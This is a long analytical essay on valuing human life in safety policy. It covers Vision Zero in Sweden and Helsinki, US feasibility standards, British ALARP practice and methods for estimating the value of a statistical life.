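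Some harms also cannot be repaired. In a 1910 Minnesota case, a shipowner kept a ship tied to someone else's dock during a violent storm. The court held that the owner was entitled to save the ship but had to pay for the damage. Keating thinks cost-benefit reasoning suits that case because money could repair the dock. A builder who has died cannot be compensated, so the terms on which builders face danger have to be fair in advance.

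These limits don't require zero risk, since people can't farm, build or drive without endangering somebody. Keating (2005), in *Pricelessness and Life*, accepts that giving up all activity would ruin lives as surely as injuries do. He is answering Calabresi, who pointed out that planners built the Mont Blanc tunnel knowing that about one man would die for each kilometre. Keating agrees that societies must trade lives against other goods, but he holds that they should put lives in significant danger only for something of comparable value. In his view, a convenience doesn't become comparable just because many people enjoy it.

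The difference between harm and benefit is a good reason to give deaths a lot of weight, but an economist can do that by putting a higher price on each death. Keating argues against setting any price, on grounds of fairness between the people who gain and the people who die. This argument also gives a point at which the ministry may stop spending, which the contractualist comparison of one builder with one commuter did not.

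That stopping point is odd, though, because a profitable industry has to buy protection that a struggling one may leave out, even though a fall is just as deadly in both. Keating concedes that letting the market set the limit is a powerful challenge to the whole approach. A feasibility standard can also protect an activity that ought to stop. If building a dam would kill more people than its flood control would save, and the dam isn't worth the money either, a cost-benefit test would cancel it, while a feasibility standard presupposes that dam building will continue. Keating acknowledges in a footnote that feasible precaution may be less protective than cost-benefit analysis in such cases.

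### Vision Zero and survivable speeds

Under Vision Zero, the policy Sweden adopted in 1997, no death or serious injury in road traffic is acceptable in the long run. Tingvall and Haworth (1999) quote one of its proposed ethical rules: "Life and health can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society". Tingvall was in charge of road safety at the Swedish road administration when parliament passed the policy. The goal has no deadline and does not cover minor injuries or crashes without injuries.

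Vision Zero also changes who is responsible for safety. Road authorities traditionally blamed crashes on whichever driver broke the rules. Under Vision Zero, drivers must still obey the rules, but the people who design roads and vehicles are ultimately responsible for safety. If drivers break the rules through ignorance, unwillingness or inability, the designers must take further steps to prevent deaths. For example, when a drunk driver crosses the centre line and kills a family, the police can prosecute the driver, and the engineers also have to explain why the road's design didn't prevent the car from crossing.

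Since people will always make mistakes, designers aim to keep the force of any likely crash low enough for a human body to survive. Tingvall and Haworth worked out how fast traffic could eventually travel on different kinds of road, assuming that cars are well designed and everyone wears a seat belt.

| Worst crash the road allows | Highest travel speed |
|---|---|
| A car hits a pedestrian | 30 km/h (19 mph) |
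| A car hits another car from the side | 50 km/h (31 mph) |
| Two cars meet head-on | 70 km/h (43 mph) |
| A car hits only the roadside or a barrier | 100 km/h (62 mph) or more |

The energy of a moving car rises with the square of its speed, so a car at 50 km/h carries nearly three times as much as one at 30 km/h. Engineers therefore sometimes accept more crashes if they happen at lower speeds. For example, drivers collide more often at roundabouts than at traffic lights, but fewer of them die because they are moving more slowly.

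For the five-mile stretch of undivided road, a cost-benefit analyst compares the $20 million cost of a crash barrier with the value of preventing two deaths. A designer following the table concludes that the road needs either a barrier or a limit of 70 km/h, because cars can meet head-on. If traffic now travels at 90 km/h, the lower limit would add about a minute and a half to each trip, or roughly 100,000 hours a year for 11,000 vehicles a day. Over twenty years the barrier would save drivers about two million hours, at a cost of about $10 per hour saved. The county still has to weigh money against time, and may well decide to build the barrier, but it can no longer keep the speed, save the money and accept the deaths.

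In practice, Swedish governments have kept that option open on many roads. Tingvall and Haworth point out that a country can always cut deaths dramatically by lowering speeds, and Sweden could have imposed the table's limits everywhere in 1997. It chose to rebuild its roads gradually, and people died in the meantime. So the rule that life can never be exchanged for other benefits doesn't describe what Sweden does.

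Defenders of Vision Zero reply that such compromises are temporary. Police forces also have limited budgets, but none aims for an economically optimal number of killings, and unsolved murders still count as failures. On this reading, Vision Zero mostly changes who has to justify the remaining deaths. A minister who uses cost-benefit analysis can accept a road with two expected deaths as good enough, while a Swedish minister has to say that it still needs to be made safer.

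According to the Swedish Transport Administration's *This is Vision Zero*, people take for granted that accidents should not kill anyone at work or in rail, sea and air transport. This is true as an aspiration, and passengers would be appalled by an airline that planned for a crash each year. But aviation officials also make trade-offs. American regulators, for example, let small children keep flying on their parents' laps.

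### Results in Sweden and Helsinki

About 540 people died on Swedish roads in 1997. Sweden's first interim target was to halve that to 270 by 2007, but the country missed it by a wide margin. *Rational policy goals* (Rosencrantz, 2006) reported that deaths were still at 440 in 2005. By 2025, however, Sweden and Norway had the lowest road death rates in Europe, at 19 per million residents, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia had Europe’s sixth-lowest road death rate in 2025* (2026). For Sweden, that means about 200 deaths, more than 60% fewer than in 1997.

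It is hard to tell how much of this fall Vision Zero caused. Cars became safer everywhere, and road deaths across the European Union fell by 15% between 2019 and 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU road deaths fell 3% in 2025 but stark gaps remain* (2026). Road deaths in Great Britain fell by 57%, from about 3,600 in 1997 to 1,538 in 2025, although for most of that time the country had no national goal of zero and judged road schemes by cost-benefit analysis. Sweden's roads were also among the safest in the world before it adopted the policy.

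Other countries with similar goals have done less well. Finland, Germany and the Netherlands each had 34 deaths per million in 2025, nearly twice the Swedish rate. Norway, which shares Sweden's goal and its low rate, then had one of its worst summers for crashes in ten years, and 91 people had died there by September, according to Statens vegvesen's *En av de verste ulykkessomrene på ti år* (2026). What a country builds after announcing the goal probably matters much more than the announcement, and a government could build the same barriers and roundabouts for other reasons.

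Helsinki, the best-known success, had no traffic deaths in the twelve months after early July 2024. Roni Utriainen, a city traffic engineer, said that many things had contributed but that speed limits were among the most important, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Helsinki*. More than half the streets now have a limit of 30 km/h, the speed in the table for places where cars and pedestrians can collide. The city has also promoted public transport and used data on crashes and driving speeds to find dangerous stretches of road.

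Helsinki's twelve months without a road death were partly luck. The city has nearly 690,000 people and recorded four road deaths in 2024 before the death-free period began, according to DW's *How Helsinki cut traffic deaths to zero with smart planning* (2025). If it averaged three deaths a year, it would still have about a 5% chance of going twelve months without one, and journalists naturally write about the city where that happens. Finland as a whole had 180 road deaths in 2025, only one fewer than in 2024, according to Statistics Finland's *Statistics on road traffic accidents 2025, December*. Tilastokeskus' *Tieliikenteessä kuoli 14 ihmistä lokakuussa 2026* (2026) gives a provisional total of 151 for January to October 2026, seven fewer than a year earlier.

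Helsinki's long decline in road deaths and injury crashes is much better evidence than a single year without deaths. In the late 1980s the city averaged about 30 road deaths and 1,000 injury crashes a year, according to Fakti's *No road deaths for a whole year* (2025). It now has 277 injury crashes a year, a fall too large to be luck. Much of the improvement presumably came before most of the 30 km/h limits, so the decline shows that a city can become very safe, but not which measures were responsible.

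### The cost of the last deaths

Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road safety researcher, criticised Vision Zero in *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?*, arguing that spending enough to remove the last road deaths could kill more people than it saved. Richer people tend to live longer, so a very expensive programme that makes a country poorer may raise its death rate from other causes. Elvik estimated that every 25 million to 317 million Norwegian kroner of lost income leads to one extra death.

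He then designed a hypothetical programme that would cut Norwegian road deaths from about 300 a year to about 90. His lowest estimate of the spending that leads to one extra death was 25 million kroner. At that rate, the programme would prevent 210 road deaths a year but cause 1,355 other deaths, a net loss of 1,145 lives.

The result depends heavily on that choice of estimate. If every 25 million kroner lost leads to one extra death, a toll of 1,355 implies a yearly loss of about 34 billion kroner. At 317 million kroner per extra death, the same programme causes only about 107 deaths and saves about 100 more lives than it costs Norway. Deaths caused and deaths prevented are equal at about 161 million kroner per extra death, well inside Elvik's range. He also acknowledged that no study had fully established that lower income causes the extra deaths, though he thought the evidence pointed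 that way. He concluded only that nobody could rule out a net loss of life.

Norway's progress since then has weakened the example. It had a little over 100 road deaths in 2025, or 19 per million people, so it has already made most of the cut in Elvik's programme. This took a quarter of a century, and some of the reduction came from better cars, at little cost to the state. The 1999 cost estimate could not include technology that had not yet been invented.

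The principle still holds, because a country that keeps adding safety measures will eventually reach one so expensive that the money would save more people in a hospital. Elvik (1999) also estimated that measures worth their cost would alone prevent about 180 deaths a year, so a country may only need to hesitate over measures to prevent the last few dozen deaths.

Elvik also makes a more philosophical argument. If Sweden wants to eliminate road deaths because it wants as few deaths as possible, it should also hold a lottery, which nobody wants, to choose healthy people to kill for their organs, since each person's organs could save several patients. But a road authority can hold that it must not build roads that kill people without believing that it must minimise all deaths by any means. An authority that gives this reply must then explain why deaths in hospitals aren't its responsibility.

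Many critics have also called Vision Zero irrational simply because nobody can achieve it. Rosencrantz applied four tests of whether a goal can guide action: it must be precise, officials must be able to measure progress towards it, they must be able to get closer to it, and it must motivate them to try. Vision Zero clearly passes the third test, because a country can get closer to zero without reaching it, just as it can get closer to justice.

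Vision Zero does less well on the other tests. Because the goal has no deadline, a government that misses one interim target can always set an easier one. The goal also provides no way to compare deaths with serious injuries. This mattered in Sweden, where deaths had fallen by 2005 but serious injuries had not. People may also give up on a goal that seems hopelessly far away, though Rosencrantz left open whether this had happened. He concluded that Vision Zero passes all four tests at least minimally. Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007), in *Vision Zero*, likewise found that the goal is not irrational.

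They are right that an unreachable goal can be worth having. But their four tests concern whether a goal motivates people to act, and a goal could pass them all while taking far too much money from hospitals. Elvik's objection therefore needs a separate answer, and the sensible one is that Sweden should keep zero as its aim while checking how many deaths each step towards it causes elsewhere.

### The cotton dust ruling

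American law protects workers with the kind of limit Keating defends. In 1978 OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, restricted cotton dust in textile mills. The dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung, which can leave workers permanently short of breath. The industry sued, arguing that OSHA should have shown that the rule's benefits were reasonable in relation to its costs.

The Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to three in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981). The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires OSHA to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, took "feasible" to mean capable of being done. On his reading, Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it wrote the law and had put workers' health first unless protecting it was impossible, so OSHA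 had no authority to weigh them again.

A year earlier, the Court had struck down OSHA's very expensive limit on benzene because the agency hadn't shown that the existing limit left a significant risk. OSHA therefore still needs a risk estimate first, to prove that the danger is serious enough to regulate. After that, the limit depends on what the industry can manage.

In construction, the cotton dust ruling applies most directly to hazards that workers breathe in or absorb. For example, it governs OSHA's 2016 limit on silica dust, which builders inhale when they cut concrete. Falls, collapsing trenches and cranes come under a different part of the Act, which calls for rules that are "reasonably necessary or appropriate". A federal appeals court accepted in 1994 that OSHA doesn't have to apply a cost-benefit test to those hazards either. But since the early 1980s, presidents have ordered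 agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major rules unless the law forbids it, so OSHA usually publishes the totals even where it can't base its decision on them.

American employers generally have to protect construction workers from falls of six feet or more, using guardrails, nets or harnesses. A contractor can't justify leaving out a guardrail by showing that it would cost $20 million per death prevented. For a few kinds of work, such as house building, an employer may use another method after showing that the usual ones are infeasible or would create a greater danger.

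### Britain's middle way

British law lets employers consider cost but gives more weight to safety. Its key phrase, "reasonably practicable", got its modern meaning in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the unsupported side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Board argued that it couldn't be expected to shore up every road in its mines. The Court of Appeal found for the miner's widow because the Board had not shown that supporting this road would have been out of proportion to the danger.

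Lord Justice Asquith explained that the employer must weigh the risk against the sacrifice of money, time or trouble needed to avoid it. The employer may leave the danger in place only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Parliament used "reasonably practicable" throughout the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which also makes employers prove that they could not reasonably have done more. Engineers call the rule ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

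HSE, the British workplace regulator, adds rough thresholds, which it set out in 2001 as guidelines.

| Yearly risk of death | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable only if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below about 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable, usually with no further action |

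The limit for the public is ten times stricter because bystanders haven't chosen the danger and usually aren't paid for it, which is close to what Waisman wants for the neighbours of a polluting plant. The limit for workers is surprisingly lax. The bridge builders' 1 in 250 risk over five years comes to 1 in 1,250 a year, so it just falls inside the tolerable range. The average British construction worker faces about 1 in 81,000. For nearly all building sites, then, what counts is whether the employer has done everything reasonably practicable. (HSE's limits don't apply to ordinary driving, but the average American's yearly risk of dying on the road, about 1 in 9,300, is above the one for the public.)

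Suppose a contractor could spend £5 million on a measure that would prevent one expected death on a large site. The official British value of preventing a fatality is now roughly £2.5 million, depending on the price year. On a plain cost-benefit test, the contractor should leave the measure out because it costs about £2.5 million more than the benefit is worth. The measure would fail at any value below £5 million, so the accuracy of the official estimate doesn't matter here.

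Under ALARP the contractor has to compare the two figures differently:

disproportion = cost of the measure ÷ value of the deaths it would prevent = £5 million ÷ £2.5 million = 2

Whether costs of twice the benefits are grossly disproportionate is a matter of judgement, because no court has fixed a number. HSE has pointed to a rule of thumb from the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Under that rule, costs could be up to three times the benefits for workers, and between two and ten times for the public, depending on how high the risk already was. At three times the benefits, the contractor would have to spend up to £7.5 million and should therefore adopt the measure. If the measure cost £10 million, four times the benefit, the contractor could probably refuse it. A contractor whose workers already faced a very low risk could refuse at a lower cost.

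Most site decisions don't require this calculation. HSE expects firms to follow established good practice, such as putting guardrails on scaffolding, and a firm can't use the calculation to justify doing less. The calculation matters mainly for unusual or expensive measures.

In this example, ALARP is nearly the same as cost-benefit analysis with a value of £7.5 million per death prevented instead of £2.5 million. The same £5 million might save two people on the roads, but the contractor wouldn't spend it there, and the contractor is the one putting these workers in danger. It seems fair that a firm should do more to avoid killing its own workers than to rescue strangers. The employer also has to prove its case, so uncertainty in the forecasts counts in the workers' favour.

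ALARP also has critics who consider it too lenient. The European Commission took Britain to court for requiring employers to ensure their workers' safety only "so far as is reasonably practicable", a qualification that didn't appear in European law. In 2007 the European Court of Justice dismissed the case, finding that the Commission hadn't shown that the British wording broke the law.

As written, the American feasibility standard is stricter than ALARP, because it doesn't excuse employers from precautions whose burden is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Yet American building sites seem to be much deadlier than British ones, even allowing for differences in counting. Inspection, training and the way firms hire subcontractors probably affect a builder's risk of death more than the wording of the test.

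### The London Olympic site

British building law also puts duties on designers, much as Vision Zero does on the roads. Under the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015, the client must arrange for a project to run safely, and designers must remove foreseeable dangers where reasonably practicable. An architect might, for example, put machinery that needs regular servicing on the ground so that nobody has to climb onto the roof.

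The construction of the Olympic Park and athletes' village for London 2012 is the best-known attempt to apply these ideas to a very large project. The Olympic Delivery Authority, the public body in charge, wrote safety requirements into its contracts and brought the heads of the main contractors together regularly to discuss them. Supervisors briefed workers each day on the jobs ahead, workers reported near misses, and the site had its own occupational health service. About 46,000 people worked there for a total of around 80 million hours, and none of them died in an accident.

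This was a fine record, but the absence of deaths is only weak evidence that the sites were safer than average. Eighty million hours is about 40,000 full-time years of work. At the British construction rate of the time, about 2.4 deaths per 100,000 workers a year, average sites would have had about one death over that many hours, and a nearly 40% chance of having none.

Injuries are more frequent than deaths, so they make better evidence. The Olympic site had about 0.17 reportable accidents per 100,000 hours, compared with an industry average of about 0.55 according to HSE. At the average rate, the site would have had around 440 such accidents, but it had fewer than 140. That gap is far too large to be luck, though differences in what firms report could explain some of it. The project also had generous public funding, an opening date fixed years in advance, and international press attention.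 A small builder putting up three houses on a tight margin has none of these, so the Olympic record can't show how much safer the same methods would make that site.

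## How reliable the death estimates and money values are

The Olympic record covers people who worked on the Olympic sites, but not anyone who died quarrying the stone, making the steel or driving either to London. That was reasonable for a public body answering for its own sites, but an analyst estimating how many people a project kills has to decide how far back to trace its materials and what to compare the project with. In the late 1970s, a Canadian physicist's choices on these two questions seemed to show that windmills were far more dangerous than nuclear reactors.

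### Where the counting stops

Herbert Inhaber, an adviser to Canada's nuclear regulator, compared eleven energy sources in a 1978 report. As Inhaber explained in *Is Solar Power More Dangerous Than Nuclear?*, he wanted to know the harm per unit of energy over the whole cycle, from mining the ore to running the plant. For each material, he multiplied the working time needed to produce it by the accident rate in that kind of work. He did the same for construction and operation, then added estimates for transport, waste and air pollution. He measured harm in working days lost to injury, disease or death, counting each death as an admittedly arbitrary 6,000 days.

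| Energy source | Days lost by workers | Days lost by the public | Total per megawatt-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 73 | 2,010 | 2,083 |
| Wind | 282 | 539 | 821 |
| Solar panels (electricity) | 188 | 511 | 699 |
| Solar heating | 103 | 9.5 | 112.5 |
| Nuclear | 8.7 | 1.4 | 10.1 |

Wind and sunlight are thinly spread, so collecting them takes a lot of steel and labour. Inhaber rightly pointed out that people die producing the steel, and that we overlook those deaths because we look only at the finished windmill. It is much less clear why a windmill would harm the public more than its workers.

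Most of the risk that Inhaber assigned to wind and solar power came from coal. He assumed that wind and solar plants would need backup power in calm or dark weather, chose coal to supply it, and added the harm from burning that coal to their totals. Rogers and Templin (1980), in *Errors in a Risk Assessment of Renewable Resources*, traced 64% of the risk from wind and 75% of the risk from solar panels to this backup. John Holdren, a Berkeley physicist and critic of nuclear power whose own work Inhaber had cited, called the reasoning "intricately fallacious". Ehrlich and Ehrlich (1979), two of Holdren's allies, wrote in their summary, *The "Inhaber Report", Part 1*, that Inhaber added no backup for nuclear plants, although they also shut down at times. He also counted construction risks for solar plants but not for conventional ones.

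Without the backup, the estimate for wind is still about 300 lost days, thirty times the nuclear figure. But Inhaber had also made plain mistakes. According to the Ehrlichs, he misread one table and confused a windmill's yearly output with its lifetime output, so at one stage he had a four-megawatt windmill needing 380,000 tons of steel, though a later error in the opposite direction cancelled part of this. Rogers and Templin, who worked for Canada's National Research Council, thought he had overestimated the materials a hundredfold and the maintenance about tenfold. With those corrections and no backup, they got 11 lost days for wind instead of 822, about the same as nuclear power. They doubted this figure too, because they didn't trust the rest of the analysis.

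An error in a windmill's weight is easy to correct with the right table. Choosing which deaths to count is harder, because it depends on the decision being made. *Letters/energy*, a letter to *Science*, reported that Inhaber's ranking reversed if both backup power and plant construction were left out. But leaving out construction altogether can't be right, because steelworkers and roofers die on the job whatever the work is for. A better rule is to count, for every option, the deaths that the decision would change. If a country adds windmills to a grid that already burns coal, it would have burned the coal it uses on calm days anyway, so the deaths from that coal don't count against the windmills. On Inhaber's own uncorrected figures, replacing coal with wind would cut the harm by about 60%.

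Under the same rule, a dam can save more lives than its construction takes. A dam that takes 10,000 worker-years to build has an expected 0.92 construction deaths at the American rate. If it then replaces coal and produces an average of 100 megawatts, Inhaber's figures imply that it avoids harm equivalent to about 35 deaths a year. *Letters/energy* noted that his estimate for coal was fifteen times as high as that of R. Caputo, whose data he relied on heavily. Even a fifteenth of 35 is more than two deaths a year, so the dam would still make up for its construction deaths within months. If the electricity only adds to what people use, the dam avoids no deaths from coal. Carlson compared deaths from building dams with lives saved by flood control, and also counting the harm avoided by replacing coal might have changed the result.

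Weaver (1979), in *Inhaber and the Limits of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, defended the attempt. Weaver was an editorial writer at the *Wall Street Journal*, and she looked into the report after the paper's features editor received furious letters about it. She noticed that Inhaber's critics wanted to get rid of the report, not improve it, and concluded that they were really offended by the assumption that energy sources could be compared on a single scale at all. She may be partly right, since arithmetical errors rarely provoke so much anger. But hundredfold errors are a good enough reason to withdraw a ranking, and Weaver doesn't take them seriously enough.

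Estimates of road deaths are much more reliable than Inhaber's. Police and hospitals count the victims directly, engineers have built hundreds of similar barriers, and deaths in the rest of the supply chain hardly affect the result. Installing the crash barrier causes an expected 0.05 deaths and prevents two. Even if making and hauling the steel caused three times as many deaths as installing it, the barrier would prevent ten times as many as it caused. The forecast may be wrong by a third or a half, enough to change the answer in a close case, but it is very unlikely to be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The money values are less reliable than the death estimates.

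### What dangerous jobs pay

The value of a statistical life (VSL) that American transport officials use comes from wages. Economists match thousands of workers to the death rates in their industries and occupations. They then use regression, a statistical method for separating several influences, to estimate how much more a job pays for each extra unit of risk when the workers have the same education, experience and so on. The last step is a division. If similar workers face yearly risks of 5 in 100,000 in one trade and 15 in 100,000 in another, and the riskier trade pays $1,000 a year more, then

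VSL = $1,000 ÷ (10/100,000) = $10 million

This calculation assumes that workers know about the difference in risk. In a firm of twenty people, ten extra deaths per 100,000 workers a year means one extra death every 500 years, so nobody could learn the difference from experience. Workers may know that roofing is more dangerous than plastering, but the method works only if they know roughly how much more dangerous it is.

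Workers also need a choice of jobs. Someone who takes a dangerous job because there is no other in town will accept it without extra pay, so the regression gives a low value for that person's life.

Researchers also struggle to separate the effect of danger on pay from the effects of other differences between workers and jobs. Highly skilled people can often get jobs that are both safer and better paid, which makes the extra pay for danger look smaller than it is. Dangerous jobs may also be dirty or far from home, and researchers who have no data on those conditions will attribute some of the extra pay for them to danger. Lavetti and Schmutte, two labour economists, write that problems of this kind have biased "nearly every empirical estimate" of the VSL from wages. Researchers can remove some of the bias by following the same people from job to job, but Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage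 Differentials in Labor Markets*, describes how doing so mainly revealed how much the other biases mattered.

*Measuring Job Risks When Hedonic Wage Models Do Not Do the Job* (2024) found little evidence that European workers in riskier jobs earn more. It also found that they are less satisfied with their jobs, other things being equal. In theory, well-informed workers in a competitive market should be equally satisfied, because higher pay would make up for the danger. These findings make European wages a less reliable basis for calculating a VSL. They are a more serious problem for the ex ante defence of the bridge, which was that each builder freely takes a small risk for at least $56,800 in extra pay. If employers don't usually pay extra for danger, a ministry can't assume that its contractors do.

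### Asking people what they would pay

Surveys can include people whom wage studies leave out, such as pensioners. The interviewer describes a risk, often with a picture, and offers a way to reduce it. Respondents either state the most they would pay or choose between options that differ in price and safety. The researcher then divides the average payment by the reduction in risk.

Surveys that ask what people would pay for safety are obviously limited because nobody actually has to pay. A less obvious problem is that the answers often barely change with the size of the risk reduction. Suppose people say they would pay $100 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, which gives a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. For a reduction of 5 in 100,000, they should offer nearly five times as much. If they still offer about $100, the VSL drops to about $2 million, so the estimate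 depends on which reduction the researcher asks about. Such answers may express general approval of safety rather than how much money people would trade for a given reduction in risk.

Good surveys test for this by asking about risks of different sizes. In the data pooled for the OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates*, surveys that reported such a test gave an average value of $6.0 million, compared with $3.7 million for those that didn't. The OECD warns that this comparison doesn't explain the gap, because it doesn't control for other differences between the surveys.

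### The studies that nobody published

Selective publication can also inflate the values from wage studies and surveys. Suppose the true value is $3 million and many small studies estimate it. By chance, some get $9 million and others get a negative number. A negative value seems absurd, so the researcher may drop it or try other statistical models until it disappears, while the $9 million estimate seems plausible and gets published. The average of the published studies will then be well above $3 million.

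Researchers test for publication selection bias by checking whether the least precise studies report the highest values, and then estimate what a perfectly precise study would have found. Correcting for the bias lowers the average value from wage studies by 70 to 80%, according to *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?* (Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles, 2012). For surveys, *Publication Selection Biases in Stated Preference Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2020) attributed about 90% of the average value to the bias.

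Cuts of that size would change many decisions. Taking 70 to 80% off the American figure of $14.2 million leaves between $2.8 million and $4.3 million. Rumble strips, at $2 million per death prevented, would still pass, but the crash barrier, at $10 million, would no longer pass.

There is good reason not to apply the correction directly to the American figure. The transport department bases that figure on wage studies that use a careful census of deaths at work, taken since 1992, and Viscusi, in *The Role of Publication Selection Bias*, found no statistically significant bias in studies of this kind. In other work, however, Viscusi found that the bias gets much worse when reviewers select what they consider the best estimate from each study, presumably because they often choose one that is close to the others. Officials who want a single credible number should therefore be wary of basing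 it on the most respected studies.

The OECD decided not to correct for publication bias. It noted that the statistical tests rest on questionable assumptions, and that many surveys rule out negative answers by design, which can look like publication bias. It also knew of no official guidance that makes the correction, but this is a weak reason, since all official guidance could contain the same error.

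### What the pooled estimates agree on

The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, published in 2025, is the largest attempt so far to combine the evidence, covering more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries. It based its main values on about 2,400 of the newer estimates. Before final adjustments, the average for the United States was $7.2 million in 2022 dollars, with a margin of error from $5.4 million to $8.9 million. Even after three years of inflation, that average is far below the official $14.2 million, and using it would make the crash barrier fail the cost-benefit test.

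Across all countries, the newer surveys averaged $5.1 million and the newer studies of actual behaviour averaged $5.7 million. The OECD takes this as a sign that the two approaches give largely similar values. The similarity looks weaker when one separates the methods and combines older and newer studies.

| Method | Average value |
|---|---|
| Extra pay for dangerous jobs | $8.4 million |
| Surveys that ask people to choose between options | $6.5 million |
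| Surveys that ask what people would pay | $4.2 million |
| Purchases, such as safer products | $3.5 million |

The highest and lowest averages both come from studies of behaviour, so an average of the two can be close to the survey values largely by chance. The OECD doesn't know why studies of purchases give such low values. These groups of studies also differ in more than method, since some methods are more common in poorer countries.

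Payson, Dwyer and Payson (2026) argue in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life* that taking the median of widely scattered results creates an illusion of consensus. This criticism is fair for a figure like $14.2 million, because the decimal point suggests more precision than anyone has. So many competing reviews now exist that Banzhaf, in *The Value of Statistical Life*, pooled six of them in a meta-analysis of meta-analyses.

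But officials often don't need much precision, as Graham and Vaupel found. At any value between $3.5 million and $14.2 million, the rumble strips pass and OSHA's old benzene proposal fails. In close cases like the barrier, analysts should say that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. The engineers could then reasonably decide on other grounds, such as whether the people at risk are the ones who gain from the road.

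### A British value from 167 people

Britain's official value has a much narrower base than the American one. It depends heavily on a survey from the 1990s with just 167 respondents, whose authors thought that people can't give sensible answers about tiny risks of death. They broke the question into steps, much as Broome recommends. People first said what they would pay for a quick cure for an injury, and what compensation would make up for having it. Then they imagined being injured already and said how much risk of death they would accept in a treatment that would otherwise cure them. The researchers combined the answers:

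value of preventing a death = value of avoiding the injury ÷ highest acceptable risk of death

If someone would pay £4,000 to avoid the injury and would accept at most a 1 in 400 risk of death to be rid of it, the implied value of preventing a death is £1.6 million. If the most they would accept were 1 in 800, the value would be £3.2 million. Few people are sure which of those risks is their limit. The British survey linked a milder injury that people could price to a worse one that they could compare with death, so an error in either step affected the result.

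Thomas and Vaughan (2015), in *Testing the validity of the "value of a prevented fatality" (VPF)*, argued that this chain of questions was an invalid way to reach the official figure. The surveyors, including Michael Jones-Lee, who had worked on such surveys since the late 1960s, defended it in Chilton, Covey and colleagues (2015), *Response to 'Testing the validity of the "value of prevented fatality" (VPF)'*. Thomas and Vaughan answered in the same volume, and two of the surveyors replied again later that year. Thomas and Waddington (2019) wrote that the surveyors' points "have been refuted", but Thomas was a party to the dispute and the surveyors didn't agree.

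By then the official value was about £1.8 million. *Fatal flaws in UK Government's price of a life* (2019) reported that Thomas, a professor of risk management at Bristol, called it invalid and far too low. His method gave £8.59 million, according to The London Economic. It uses the J-value, which is the cost of a safety measure divided by the most it would be reasonable to spend on the extra life expectancy the measure brings. That maximum depends on what people earn and how they trade income against free time. A measure with a J-value above 1 costs too much.

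The small sample can't explain a gap this large. Even if the standard deviation of the answers were one and a half times their average, a sample of 167 would put the average within about 23% of the truth. The range would be roughly £1.4 million to £2.2 million, far below £8.59 million. The two figures differ because of their methods. Thomas avoids the weaknesses of survey answers by assuming a formula for how income and length of life make people better off, but nobody asks the people at risk whether the formula is right. NERA, a firm of economic consultants, praised the early J-value papers as "useful and impressive" in its *Review of the J-value literature* (2009), but thought their data could have shown more simply that different regulators imply different values per death prevented.

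The contractor's £5 million measure fails a plain cost-benefit test at the official value but would pass easily at £8.59 million. ALARP probably requires the measure at either value, so it gives some protection against a value that is too low. HSE's *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health* has since set out how a new survey might work.

### New Zealand raises its value

New Zealand did run a new survey. Its official value of a life dated from the early 1990s, when it was NZ$2 million, according to the Ministry of Transport. Officials had only indexed it since, and by 2022 it was about NZ$4.9 million. Researchers then interviewed 7,817 people face to face, according to *New Zealanders statistically value a life at $12.5M NZD*, and in April 2023 the transport agency, Waka Kotahi, raised the value to NZ$12.5 million. The agency published the new value in a 429-page manual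 "with no fanfare, no press release, no ministerial statement", according to Greater Auckland's *New values of time and life* (2023).

If the agency could prevent three expected deaths by rebuilding a junction for NZ$20 million, the cost would be about NZ$6.7 million per death prevented. The scheme would have failed in 2022 and passed in 2023, though neither the junction nor its users had changed. If the new value is right, the agency had probably been rejecting schemes like this for years, and by its own standard people died because the old value was out of date. If the new value is too high, the agency will now spend money on roads that would do more good elsewhere. The survey was far bigger than the British one, but NZIER, a New Zealand economics institute, still puts the plausible range for the new value at NZ$8.1 million to NZ$16.9 million.

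Officials could have raised the value much earlier. NZIER reports that a 1998 update put it at about NZ$4 million, a little over 50% above the figure then in use. Officials didn't adopt the update, partly because they feared that such a rise would change the value of safety relative to travel time and distort investment decisions. That concern was reasonable if the value of time was equally out of date. Otherwise it was mistaken, because an agency should change that ratio when it learns that people care more about safety than it had assumed.

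The new ratio relies on two different kinds of choice. Waka Kotahi's *Putting values on road safety, travel time and reliability* (2023) reports that the final survey found the value of time by asking people to choose between routes, and the value of preventing deaths and injuries by asking them to choose between investments. People choose routes as travellers, but may think more like policymakers when choosing investments. Dutch experiments suggest that this change in perspective can considerably affect the results.

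### Poorer countries

The OECD's average value for low- and middle-income countries is about $1 million, compared with $7.1 million or more for rich ones. People with less money can pay less for safety, so any method based on what they would give up will produce this gap. For countries without good studies of their own, the OECD advises scaling the value by income per person. A country with a tenth of the average income in its group would use a tenth of the group's value.

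Even this rule is uncertain, because willingness to pay may rise faster than income, in which case the value in a poor country should be lower still. A country with a tenth of the rich-country income would use $710,000 if the income elasticity is 1, meaning that the value changes in proportion to income, but about $225,000 if it is 1.5. Between two surveys in China, eleven years apart, the estimated value rose 25-fold. That implies an elasticity of about 3, and the rise seems too large for income alone to explain.

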